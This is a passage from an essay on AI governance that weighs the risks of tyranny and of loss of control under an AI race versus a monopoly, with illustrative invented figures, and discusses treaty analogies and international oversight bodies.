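A successful monopoly might be dangerous too. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a winner's power over its own citizens applies to any sole owner of superintelligence. If nobody could limit that power, they write, the best outcome might be "enlightened despotism". If a world authority became a dictatorship, it would also have no foreign rivals to put pressure on it, as the armies that ended Nazi rule in Germany did, or as television did by showing East Germans how people lived in the West.

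Competition can therefore also improve security. Suppose a race carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI and a 2 percent chance of permanent tyranny, while a monopoly carries a 4 percent chance of losing control and a 9 percent chance of tyranny. The monopoly would be much less likely to lose control of AI, which is what worries most critics of the race, but its total risk would be slightly higher, at 13 percent compared with 12. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the example illustrates why a proposal to end competition has to address the risk of tyranny as well as the risk of losing control of AI.

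Having fewer developers reduces the unilateralist's curse, but having only one creates a danger of tyranny. A small group under common rules might be a reasonable compromise. In the earlier example, having three developers instead of ten lowers the chance that somebody builds the unsafe design from 40 to 14 percent. But three developers could collude, so outsiders would still need some power over them.

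Countries can also stop a race without ending competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Chemical companies kept competing, but they now sold substitutes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about AI. If developers lose more by breaking safety rules than by following them, careful developers gain an advantage over careless ones. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, since the chemical companies could develop replacements that did much the same job, and nobody yet has a safe substitute for superintelligence.

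Governments can impose such rules on companies at home, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no legitimate authority can impose them on states. An international body strong enough to stop any country's project might also be strong enough to abuse its position. A body that could inspect and halt projects but built no advanced AI itself would be less threatening, although member states would have to supply the force it needed.

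Rules about how to build AI would do little to prevent human irrelevance, because companies and armies would still compete in how they used it. To prevent it, they would also have to agree on which decisions not to hand over to AI. Such an agreement would be harder to check than a limit on computing power, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell whether a minister who signs an AI's recommendation has thought about it.
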